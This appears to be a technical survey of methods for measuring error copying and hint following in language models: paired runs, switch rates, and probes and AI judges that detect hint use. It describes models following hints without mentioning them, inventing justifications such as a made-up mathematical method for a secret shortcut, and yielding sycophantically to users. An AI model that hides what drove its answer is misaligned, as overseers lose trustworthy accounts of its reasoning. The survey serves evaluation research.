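Larger students could repeat fewer of a supervisor's errors than smaller students just by being more accurate, even if none of them copy the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 30% of items, and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with a student's purely because some items are hard. A student with a 20% error rate is then wrong on 38% of the items that the supervisor gets wrong, while a student with a 10% error rate is wrong on 24% of them. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared pairs of language models with pairs of probes on the models' activations. Both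 models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their text answers, while both probes in a pair accepted 9.1%. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated.

Models can share errors even without a known connection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

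A student trained on true labels shows how much overlap to expect without copying. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 300 of 1,000 items, its student repeats 120 of these errors, and the same model trained on true labels makes 75 of them. Only the difference of 45 errors is evidence that the student learned errors from its supervisor. A second student trained on true labels would show how much of that difference could be chance variation between training runs.

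Goel and colleagues made this comparison for 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same language tasks. They looked at items that the supervisor got wrong and a student trained on true labels got right. On these items, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time and made the supervisor's error the other 28.1%. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain these errors, because the same model got the items right when trained on true labels. The student also learned correct answers from its supervisor. It was right on 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong.

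An experiment by Burns and colleagues gives even clearer evidence. They added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's answer. On average, the students then closed 0.2% of the accuracy gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The questions were no harder, so difficulty can't explain the drop.

Another approach is to plant an error that the student would almost never make by itself, so that any large increase must come from the teacher. Li and colleagues trained their larger models, the teachers, to end some lists of eight items after the seventh. The teachers did this in about a fifth of their outputs, while the students initially did it in at most one of 808. The students' error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps under forward KL, a training objective that moves the student directly towards the teacher's choices. It rose by less than 0.05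 points under reverse KL, which makes only small updates to choices that the student gives low probability. In one model family, the copied error did not appear when the student always chose its most likely next token, so a tester should also sample answers at random.

When answers are open-ended, a tester can count exact repeats of a supervisor's error separately from other mistakes. *Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for a model trained on a teacher's feedback. It uses questions where the teacher is known to have made a false claim. The model repeated that claim in 7.2% of its responses after standard training and in 3.6% after training with a method designed to filter out the teacher's errors.

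The baseline can also come from testing a model without showing it the error. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model continued a student's flawed solutions. The teacher reached the student's wrong answer 1% of the time when it started from scratch and 35% of the time when it started from the longest excerpt of the student's text. Since it rarely made that mistake by itself, it was clearly following the text.

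All these comparisons need some true labels or errors that the tester planted. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that for a class of simple linear students, no procedure can reliably tell without true labels whether the student has become better or worse than its supervisor, however much unlabelled data is available. Knowing the supervisor's accuracy isn't enough to tell either, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in both scenarios, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

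### 5. The model copies only when it is unsure

A model may ignore the hint when it knows the answer and follow it when it doesn't. If most test items are easy, the average will then hide the copying. In this example with ten answers and independent hints, the model never copies on easy items and copies on 60% of hard ones:

| | 800 easy items | 200 hard items | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
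| Copying share | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Hint agreement | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| True accuracy with the hint | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

A copying share of 0.12 describes neither group, and it would badly mislead someone who planned to use the model on hard questions. The average also makes the model look more capable than it is. The formula for accuracy on items the model works out itself gives 0.92, but the model's accuracy without a hint is 0.84. The formula's figure is higher because the model copies only on items it would often get wrong.

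The solution is to split the items by difficulty and score each group separately. Safer measures of difficulty are the model's accuracy without the hint and the accuracy of a control model trained with random hints. The tester must not use the answers the model gave with the hint, because copying a wrong hint produces a wrong answer. Those items would all end up in the hard group, and copying would seem to be concentrated there even if it were equally common everywhere.

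Burns and colleagues measured the difficulty of items using models of increasing size, all trained on true labels. An item's difficulty was the size of the smallest model that got it right, provided that all the larger ones did too. If the first, third and fourth of four models got an item right but the second got it wrong, the item's difficulty was the third model's size. They also tried human ratings for chess puzzles but caution that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models. When they had GPT-4 rate questions, it tended to rate longer ones as harder, even though the extra context sometimes made them easier for small models.

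Splitting the items also leaves fewer in each group. With 200 hard items, the copying share of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.04. A test set drawn mostly from easy items may need more hard ones.

### 6. Nobody thought to test the hint that matters

A hint score covers only the cues on the tester's list. *UNMASK* searches for unknown shortcuts in text classifiers and then checks whether the classifier relies on them.

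1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The system repairs faulty code, removes near-duplicates and runs each remaining pattern on all the texts.
3. It tests each pattern for an association with a label on one part of the data, with a correction for the number of tests. It then repeats the test on the other part and keeps only the patterns that pass both times.
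4. It applies the screening test described in the previous section and drops the patterns that fail.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, the system concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

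The researchers tried this on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The system found ten patterns, including shortcuts that researchers already knew about, such as taking many shared words as a sign of implication and a negation as a sign of contradiction. BERT relied on nine of the patterns, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, relied on six. These counts were the same in all three training runs.

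Neither model relied on one of the strongest patterns in the data, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher with this pattern. A strong cue in the data is therefore a reason to test a model, but it doesn't show that the model uses the cue.

Two collections of reviews labelled as positive or negative served as a check for false alarms. The system again found ten patterns in each, but they were mostly sentiment words, which the classifier is supposed to use. It had enough examples to test five patterns in one collection and eight in the other, and found that BERT relied on none of them. This check used only one training run.

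The system found patterns in a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, covering six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked. It missed the terms for men and women. A simpler search that ranked single words by their association with the label found only insults in its top ten, and none of the identity groups.

The patterns were also useful for retraining. The best of several methods raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 percentage points, to 65%. HANS is a test set designed to expose reliance on shared words and similar cues.

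The search can find only patterns that a line of code can express, so it misses cues such as topic and style. When the researchers ran the first three steps on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the 95 candidates for one category survived. They could not tell whether that category had no surface cues or only cues that the code couldn't express.

The edits are imperfect too. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit may also change something besides the pattern, and when a text contains several patterns, the system removes them together. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on any one pattern's effect.

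## Finding which answers a language model owes to a hint

When the hint is a line in the prompt, such as "an expert says the answer is B", a tester can delete the line and ask the question again. This shows what the model answers without the hint, which a comparison with the hint label alone can't show. Mirtaheri and Belkin also ran each of their questions without a hint, then sorted the answers to the hinted prompts into three groups:

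- **Motivated:** the model gives the hinted answer, but gave a different one without the hint.
- **Resistant:** the model gave a different answer without the hint and keeps it.
- **Aligned:** the model gives the hinted answer both with and without the hint.

In a few remaining cases, the model changed its answer to one that the hint didn't suggest.

### Why hint agreement is not enough

Hint agreement adds the motivated answers to the aligned ones. In this invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions with the same hints, many of which are correct:

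| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 15 | 35 |
| Aligned | 45 | 25 |
| Resistant | 38 | 38 |
| Switches between two answers the hint doesn't suggest | 2 | 2 |
| **Hint agreement** | 60% | 60% |
| **Switch rate** | 15/55 = 27% | 35/75 = 47% |

Model X often agrees with the hints because it answers those questions correctly without them. Model Y answers fewer questions correctly without hints and switches to the hinted answer more often. The switch rate distinguishes the two by excluding questions on which a model gave the hinted answer without the hint. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model changes to the hinted answer when the hint is added.

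Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 online posts in which people asked if they had been in the wrong. Readers had clearly judged that all 100 were at fault. When a hint stated that an expert disagreed, the model gave the expert's answer on 95 posts. This figure alone doesn't show copying, because there were only two possible answers and the hint was always wrong, so any mistake would match it. Without the hint, the model gave the expert's answer on 37 posts. If it kept that answer on all 37 when given the hint, it switched on 58 of the other 63, a switch rate of 92%.

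### Which questions to count

Published switch rates use different denominators. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. DeepSeek R1 switched to that answer on 18.7% of questions, excluding those where it was already the model's answer. Including those questions lowers the rate to 14.0%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) divides by all hinted runs, so its rates are lower than they would be if it excluded such questions.

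Separating correct hints from wrong ones also helps. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measure harmful following on questions that the model gets right without a hint, and helpful following on questions that it gets wrong. The two scores distinguish a model that ignores all hints, which scores low on both, from one that can tell good hints from bad ones, which scores low only on harmful following.

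*CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly without them. If the model switches to the hinted answer, this is therefore unlikely to be one of its usual errors. The questions are also open-ended, which makes it harder to guess the hinted answer by chance.

Gupta and colleagues describe two pitfalls in scoring multiple-choice answers. Some testers save time by reading the answer from the first token of the model's output, but on up to a fifth of prompts this differed from the answer the model went on to write. A preference for one letter can also look like resistance to hints. After one kind of training, a small model answered D on 54% of questions that had no hint. A model that answers D whatever the prompt contains appears to resist every hint to A, B or C. Testers should check how often the model chooses each letter without a hint.

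### Why one run per prompt can mislead

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers B on 30% of runs, and a hint pointing to B has no effect. If a tester runs the prompt once without the hint and once with it, the answer will change from something else to B in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of attempts. The tester will label these answers motivated and calculate a switch rate of 0.21/0.7 = 30%, although the true rate is zero.

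Chance moves answers away from the hint just as often. The tester can cancel the two effects by running both prompts many times and comparing how often each produces the hinted answer. If this share is p₀ without the hint and p₁ with it, the switch rate is

s = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

In the example, p₀ and p₁ are both 0.3, so s is zero. If the hint raised p₁ to 0.8, s would be 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The formula for s is the same as the one for the copying share on an independent test set, except that the measured p₀ replaces the chance level 1/K.

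*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) calls the numerator, p₁ − p₀, the biased reasoning rate and measures it with hints that always point to a wrong answer. For GPT-3.5, the rate was 23 percentage points when the user suggested the wrong answer, 52 when a black square marked it after marking the right answers in earlier examples, and 67 when the prompt contained an argument for it. The name reflects the paper's finding that the model's reasoning almost never mentioned the hint.

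Averaged over many questions, p₁ − p₀ is unbiased even with one run per prompt, because the chance switches cancel out. Repeated runs matter most for identifying which individual questions the hint affects. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran a reasoning model 100 times on each question with a wrong hint and 100 times without it. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. Even with 100 runs per condition, if the true share is 30% in both, the difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a search through many questions will find some 10-point rises by chance.

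Testers can remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely token. Mirtaheri and Belkin did this, with one run per prompt, and so did Young. But a harmless change to the prompt can still alter the answer. When Chua and Evans added "Please answer this question:", between 1% and 4% of answers changed, depending on the model. For most hints, the switch rate was well above this level. But when the hint was an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, one Gemini model switched on 2.2% of questions, which is not clearly more than its 1.4% with the neutral phrase.

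Reusing the unhinted run adds another risk. Young compares one unhinted answer with the answers under six different hints, so if that answer is unusual, it can produce several false switches. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) allows for this in its margins of error by resampling whole scenarios, each with all its runs, instead of single answers.

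### How much hints change the answers

Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash correct and incorrect hints on 400 problems with open-ended answers, 100 from each of four collections. On GSM-Hard, a set of difficult school maths problems, Gemini's accuracy was 68.04% without a hint, about 87% with correct hints and 44.96% with incorrect ones. Incorrect hints lowered GPT-4o's accuracy less, from 67.68% to 58.18%. On a set of logic problems, correct hints raised Gemini's accuracy from 41% to 82%. On MATH-500, where Gemini scored 92% without a hint, incorrect hints lowered its accuracy by only about five points.

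The accuracy figures don't show how many of the new errors matched the hint. They also leave out answers in the wrong format, which can hide a large effect. On AIME, a set of competition problems, Gemini's accuracy fell only from 68.49% to 62.86% when the hint was a wrong answer attributed to a professor. But the share of answers in the required format fell from 73% to 35%, so the number of correct answers in that format fell from 50 to 22 out of 100. Some of the badly formatted answers may have been right, but a tester can't assume that the hint didn't affect them.

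Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of wrong hint. Averaged over the hints, the share of runs in which a model switched to the hinted answer ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The most effective hint presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

The wording of a hint can matter more than its category. The most effective hint in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments was an earlier answer presented as the model's own, and the weakest was a tag marking the correct choice, but in Young's experiments the tag worked better than the earlier answer. One likely reason is that Mirtaheri and Belkin inserted the earlier answer as a turn in the conversation, whereas Young only added a sentence claiming that the model had given it. The task matters too, since Mirtaheri and Belkin's models resisted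 hints most on algebra problems and switched answers much more often on common-sense questions.

### Whether the reasoning mentions the hint

How often the chain of thought mentions a hint depends partly on its form. In *Unspoken Hints*, when a correct hint stated the answer, the models often mentioned it less than 10% of the time, even though their accuracy improved. When the hint gave the answer as a sum to work out, they mentioned it over 80% of the time on GSM-Hard and MATH-500. On the logic problems, they mentioned a supposedly leaked answer in 1% to 3% of cases and a professor's answer in 17% to 47%.

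Reasoning models tend to acknowledge the hint more often. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the answers that switched, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. In Young's tests, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These figures depend heavily on the judge. On the same 10,276 switched answers, one AI judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7%, while a combination of keyword rules and three other AI judges found one in 82.6%. The figures also depend on which text the judge reads. A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who reads only the answer usually won't see the hint mentioned.

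When a model gives a motivated answer without mentioning the hint, the comparison shows that the answer changed. That the model chose the answer first and then invented reasons for it is an inference, as *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) points out. Macar and colleagues tested how the hint's influence builds up. They took reasoning that a model had written with a hint but that never mentioned the hint, and gave longer and longer parts of it to the same model without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions along the way.

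### The 2026 re-test of Claude models

In 2025, Anthropic began to report that hint tests no longer worked well on its models. In the Claude 4 system card, the document published with the model, it wrote that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, it described the results of its earlier tests as no longer meaningful, because those tests relied on misbehaviour that recent models rarely showed.

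A 2026 re-test of ten Claude models and twenty others found evidence against this. It used six kinds of hint on general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. Every Claude model still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong, and newer models followed them less than older ones. Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a wrong answer that the user suggested, which fits Anthropic's description. But it followed a wrong answer marked with a black square on 24% of the questions counted, and was most susceptible to what looked like leaked grading code. A tester who used only the user's suggestions as hints could have concluded that the model ignores hints.

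The results for correct hints are less certain. A correct hint can cause a switch only on questions that the model first gets wrong, and most of the Claude models got only 14 to 63 of the general-knowledge questions wrong. When asked again without a hint, Sonnet 4.5 corrected about 15% of its earlier errors and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%, so some apparent switches to a correct hint would have happened without it. This problem doesn't affect the figures for wrong hints, which remain evidence that Claude models still follow them.

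The re-test also found that models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points across all 30 models. The difference fell to 19 points when questions that a model had answered correctly at least once in repeated runs without a hint were left out. For many of the newer models, only a summary of the reasoning was available, so their acknowledgement rates aren't directly comparable with those of older models.

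### What the method costs and what it cannot give

The number of runs is the number of questions times the number of prompt versions times the runs per version. Young's design runs each of 498 questions once in each of 7 prompt versions, for 3,486 runs per model. Qwen3.5-27B wrote a median of 2,888 reasoning tokens per run, so the full set takes roughly 10 million tokens. With 100 runs per version, as in *Thought Branches*, the total would be about a billion.

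The comparison also requires a hint that the tester can identify and remove. Finding one in ordinary use takes more work. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system in which an AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 with a leading model as the agent, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one.

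Even many reruns can't show for certain whether the hint caused one particular answer. Suppose a model answers B on 80 of 100 runs with a hint to B and on 30 of 100 without it. Of the 80 hinted runs that gave B, between 10 and 30 would have done so anyway, and the two counts alone can't narrow that range. The hint therefore made the difference in 50 to 70 of them, or 63% to 88%. The tester can give this range for the question but can't tell which of the 80 answers the hint caused.

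Without a rerun, a motivated answer and an aligned one look the same, because both match the hint and the reasoning may not mention it in either case. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that describe a model's activations could help an AI agent predict the effect of editing a prompt. None of the three tools made the agent's predictions better than reading the conversation alone. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes specifically to tell motivated answers from aligned ones, using labels from the paired runs.

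## Training a probe to detect hint use

Comparing paired runs requires a second run for every answer and a hint that the tester can remove. The tester can instead use paired runs once, to label a training set for a probe. After training, the probe needs only the activations from a single run, even when the hint can't be removed.

To build such a probe, the tester has to choose a label, a layer and token, a type of classifier, a way to split the data and other methods to compare the probe with. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained theirs on three open models: Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. They took questions from four collections: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC-Challenge (science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and AQuA (algebra word problems). They used the three kinds of hint described earlier (an expert's opinion, an earlier reply and a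 tag) and trained separate probes for each of the 36 combinations of model, collection and hint.

### What the probe should predict

The simplest label is the option the hint points to. Mirtaheri and Belkin first trained probes to predict it from the activations at the end of the reasoning. Except for the earlier-reply hint, they left out responses whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the probes couldn't rely on an open mention. For Qwen and Gemma, the probes predicted the hinted option with over 86% accuracy on every dataset and for every kind of hint, compared with 20% or 25% by chance. For Llama, the accuracy was lower but still well above chance.

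A probe trained on this label can't show whether the model used the hint, because the hint is part of the prompt and the model can represent it whether or not it affects the answer. Accuracy stayed high even on responses that did not follow the hint. A model that represents "the expert says B" and then generates an argument for C would produce as clear a probe signal as one that copies B.

To detect use, the label has to record what the hint did to the answer, which the tester learns from the paired runs. The right comparison depends on when the probe is applied:

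| Label | Positive cases | Negative cases | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted option | one class for each option | none | the hint is decodable |
| Effect, after the reasoning | motivated answers | aligned answers | the probe can separate answers that match the hint for different reasons |
| Effect, before the reasoning | motivated answers | aligned and resistant answers | the probe can predict a switch before the model writes anything |

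After the reasoning, the probe doesn't need to identify resistant answers, because they can be recognized by comparing them with the hint. Before the reasoning, there is no answer to compare, so the probe has to separate cases where the model will switch to the hinted answer from all other cases.

An effect label can also be based on probabilities. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel et al., 2026) counts a response as influenced if the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than 0.1. This includes influence that comparing answers would miss, such as a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 when another option is still more likely. However, a probe trained on this label detects influence whether or not the answer changed, so its positive rate isn't comparable with a switch rate.

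### Which layer and token to use

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested up to 16 layers in each model: the first three, the last three and ten evenly spaced ones. Probes for the effect of the hint did better in deeper layers in all three models, so the main results come from the last layer. The best layer for recovering the hinted option varied from layer 20 in Qwen to layer 34 in Gemma. A tester should choose the layer using validation questions, because the best of 16 test scores will be high partly by luck.

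The choice of token can matter even more. For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, a probe at layer 20 recovered the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to the chance level of 25% in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

The model can still access the hint during the dip, because attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, lets it retrieve information from the prompt. Each probe reads the activations on only one token, so a tester who sampled only the middle of the reasoning would wrongly conclude that the hint had disappeared.

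When it is unclear which tokens will contain the information, an attention probe can use the whole text. It learns a vector **q** and gives each token *t*, with activation **h**ₜ, a weight αₜ = e^(**q**·**h**ₜ) / Σ e^(**q**·**h**ₛ), where the sum runs over all tokens *s*. It then averages the activations with these weights and applies a linear classifier to the result.

The type of probe made a large difference in *Reasoning Theater*, a study by Goodfire, a company that researches model internals. The probes predicted which option a reasoning model would finally choose on MMLU questions. Averaged over all positions in the reasoning, the best attention probes were right 87.98% of the time, while linear probes on single tokens never exceeded 31.85%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A poor result from a single-token probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from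 the model's activations.

### Linear or non-linear

A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin's main probe is a recursive feature machine (RFM), a non-linear classifier that learns which directions in the activations matter for the label. It works as follows:

1. Start with a matrix M that treats all directions alike.
2. Measure the similarity of any two activation vectors **x** and **x′** as K(**x**, **x′**) = exp(−√((**x** − **x′**)ᵀM(**x** − **x′**)) / L). Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the constant L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
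3. Fit a predictor f(**x**) = Σ αᵢK(**x**ᵢ, **x**), which scores a new vector by its similarity to the training vectors **x**ᵢ. The fit chooses the weights αᵢ so that f comes close to the training labels (1 or 0), with a penalty λ that discourages overfitting.
4. At each training vector, calculate the gradient ∇f, which shows how the prediction changes when each activation changes slightly. Replace M with the average of ∇f(**x**ᵢ)∇f(**x**ᵢ)ᵀ over the N training vectors.
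5. Return to step 2 with the new M. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran ten rounds.

Step 4 makes M large in directions that affect the prediction and small in those that don't. Suppose two vectors differ by 1 in one direction and 3 in another. Their ordinary distance is √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2. If the learned M has a weight of 4 for the first direction and 0 for the second, the distance becomes √(4·1 + 0·9) = 2, and the large but irrelevant difference no longer counts.

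They tried 18 combinations of settings for each probe and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation questions. To identify which option was hinted, they trained one RFM per option and compared their scores.

RFMs matched or beat linear probes in most of the 36 combinations, especially before the reasoning. After the reasoning, RFMs did better for Qwen and Gemma and linear probes did better for Llama, so it makes sense to fit both. A linear probe takes less compute and gives the tester a single direction to remove or change in later experiments.

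### Keeping each question on one side of the split

For three of the collections, Mirtaheri and Belkin used 3,200 questions for training and 800 others for testing. For ARC-Challenge, they used 800 for training and 200 for testing. They set aside a fifth of each training set to choose the probe's settings.

Keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the train/test split matters even more when the label describes the question as a whole. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for testing tools that analyse a model's reasoning. For the two tasks that concern hints and suggestions, they ran Qwen3-32B 50 times on each question with the suggestion and 50 times without. If the suggestion shifted the answers enough, they labelled all the runs that agreed with it as influenced. They split the data by question because a probe tested on questions it had seen in training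 could recognise the question and repeat its label without detecting anything about the reasoning.

One of their test sets has 1,196 runs but only 20 questions, so results on it are imprecise.

### Comparing the probe with a model that reads the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin compared their probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. GPT-5-nano received the hinted prompt, a description of the hint, and the tested model's reasoning and answer. It then scored from 0 to 1 how likely the tested model was to have answered differently without the hint. RFM probes applied at the end of the reasoning separated motivated from aligned answers with clearly higher AUROCs than GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, and slightly higher ones for Llama. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the complete text.

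In one ARC-Challenge example, Qwen answered A without a hint and B when a tag marked B as correct. Its reasoning supported B without mentioning the tag. GPT-5-nano classified the answer as not motivated by the hint, but the probe scored the response 0.954.

The probes' average AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 on the harder task of predicting a switch among all hinted prompts before the model had written any reasoning. A probe with that performance could select prompts for a paired run but would make too many mistakes to replace the paired run.

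The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-5-nano was given none. Neither method was compared with the simpler one of guessing from whether the hint is correct. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly without a hint, and the tester runs each question four times, with a hint to a different option each time. If the model always keeps its answer when the hint agrees with it, there are 100 aligned answers, and the hint is correct in 80 of them. In the other 300 runs, the hint is correct in only 20. If the model switches to the hinted option in 30% of these runs, whether the hint is right or wrong, there are 90 motivated answers, and the hint is correct in 6 of them.

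A detector that uses only the answer key and flags every wrong hint would catch 84 of the 90 motivated answers, or 93%, and wrongly flag 20 of the 100 aligned ones. Its AUROC would be (0.93 + 0.80)/2 = 0.87, even though it has no information about how the model reached its answer. Some of a probe's success could also come from separating right hints from wrong ones, if the activations encode whether the hinted option looks right. A tester can check for this by scoring the probe separately on correct and wrong hints, a comparison that Mirtaheri and Belkin leave to future work.

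### A hint that is always correct

Ivanova and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed their task. In early versions the hint could be wrong, and language models that read the reasoning reached AUROCs above 0.96, often by checking whether the answer was right. In the final version, the prompt states that a Stanford professor favours an answer, and that answer is always correct. Following the professor and solving the question then lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the hint.

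A detector's score is its true-positive rate multiplied by its true-negative rate. The true-positive rate is the share of influenced runs that it flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of independent runs that it does not flag. A detector with rates of 90% and 70% scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A detector that flags every run scores zero because its true-negative rate is zero. One that flags runs at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so 0.25 is treated as chance. For the hint and suggestion tasks, the true-positive rate is also adjusted to allow for runs that would have given the suggested answer anyway.

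The score depends on the detector's threshold, which was set on validation data and kept fixed for the out-of-distribution test. A detector can therefore rank new cases fairly well and still score close to zero if nearly all of them fall on one side of the threshold. AUROC is also reported for this reason.

They compared these methods:

- a linear probe
- an attention probe
- a probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary
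- a classifier that uses only how often each word occurs in the reasoning, with more weight on rarer words
- GPT-5.2 reading the reasoning, with and without labelled examples

The out-of-distribution test used PIQA, a collection of questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Detector | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | moderately lower |
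| Word-frequency classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | 0.63 | moderately lower |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 also scored 0.77 in distribution when it had a few labelled examples. Reading the reasoning was therefore the best method in distribution, and a word count did about as well as two of the three probes. The attention probe came first on PIQA, but that test set has only 20 questions, so the probe's apparent improvement from 0.60 to 0.67 may be chance.

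The post is inconsistent about the size of the main dataset. It gives 740 questions in the task description, but the listed sources add up to 450 (198 + 102 + 100 + 50) and the table of splits adds up to 603 (393 for training, 91 for validation and 119 for testing). The table is the most detailed of the three and also accounts for 6,199 runs, so 603 is the safest figure for the data behind the in-distribution scores.

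The descriptions of the content also conflict. The table covers moral dilemmas, but a caption attributes the same results to maths, science and medical questions. A moral dilemma has no agreed correct answer, so a hint to it can't be "always correct". It is unclear how far the in-distribution scores reflect that design.

Even when the hint is always correct, a detector can rely on other clues, such as the source of the question. Across the four sources, the average switch rate was 0.58 for medical exam questions and 0.41 for graduate-level science, but 0.02 for MMLU and zero for ARC-Challenge. On that data, a detector could do well by recognising medical questions. The tester can prevent this by taking influenced and independent examples from the same source and matching them for difficulty.

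### When the probe may be detecting uncertainty

Ivanova and colleagues' other task of this kind tested for sycophancy, here meaning adopting the user's stated opinion. The model judged whether the writers of online posts were in the wrong, with and without a sentence such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think". The researchers kept only posts on which human voters largely agreed.

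An example counted as influenced only if the user's opinion raised agreement by more than 30 percentage points and the model gave that answer in fewer than 15% of runs without the opinion. The second condition keeps the labels fairly accurate. If agreement rose from 14% to 45%, at most about a third of the matching answers would have occurred anyway. If it rose from 50% to 81%, that share could be over 60%.

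On in-distribution data, the linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 with examples scored 0.83. When the task changed to judging whether online comments were sarcastic, the probes and GPT-5.2 both fell to about chance, and the word-frequency classifier's score fell the least. The AUROCs fell less than these scores, so much of the drop came from thresholds that did not suit the new task.

A much simpler signal, the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, did about as well as the best methods. After each sentence of the reasoning, the researchers interrupted the model, added "So, the answer is:" and recorded the probability of each option. They then calculated the entropy, −Σp ln p, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the options. With two options, it is 0.69 when both are equally likely and 0.20 when the split is 95% to 5%. Entropy alone gave an AUROC of 0.83, because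 influenced runs tended to have higher entropy throughout.

People are easier to sway when they are unsure, and this model seems to be too. A probe that detects uncertainty will therefore score well on sycophancy labels, but it would also flag answers the model reached independently while unsure. To distinguish sycophancy from uncertainty, a tester can match influenced and independent runs by entropy and score the probe on the matched set. If its AUROC falls to about 0.5, the probe was detecting uncertainty.

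### Describing hint use in words

A decoder can turn activations into a written description instead of a score. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder that reduces each token's activations to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A language model then uses these concepts to answer questions about the model they came from.

The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 50 questions about large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th. The model could answer them only when the prompt supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut", so its correct answers depended on the hint. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever mathematical method. The decoders revealed the hint far more often than the model did. The best decoder received the full activations instead of only 16 concepts, which suggests that the compression lost relevant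 information.

The decoders received activations from the user's message, which contained the hint, so they could have reported that a shortcut was present without detecting that the model used it. The model used the hint on every test item, so a decoder that always answered "yes" would also have had a perfect score. A stricter test would add prompts containing hints that the model does not use.

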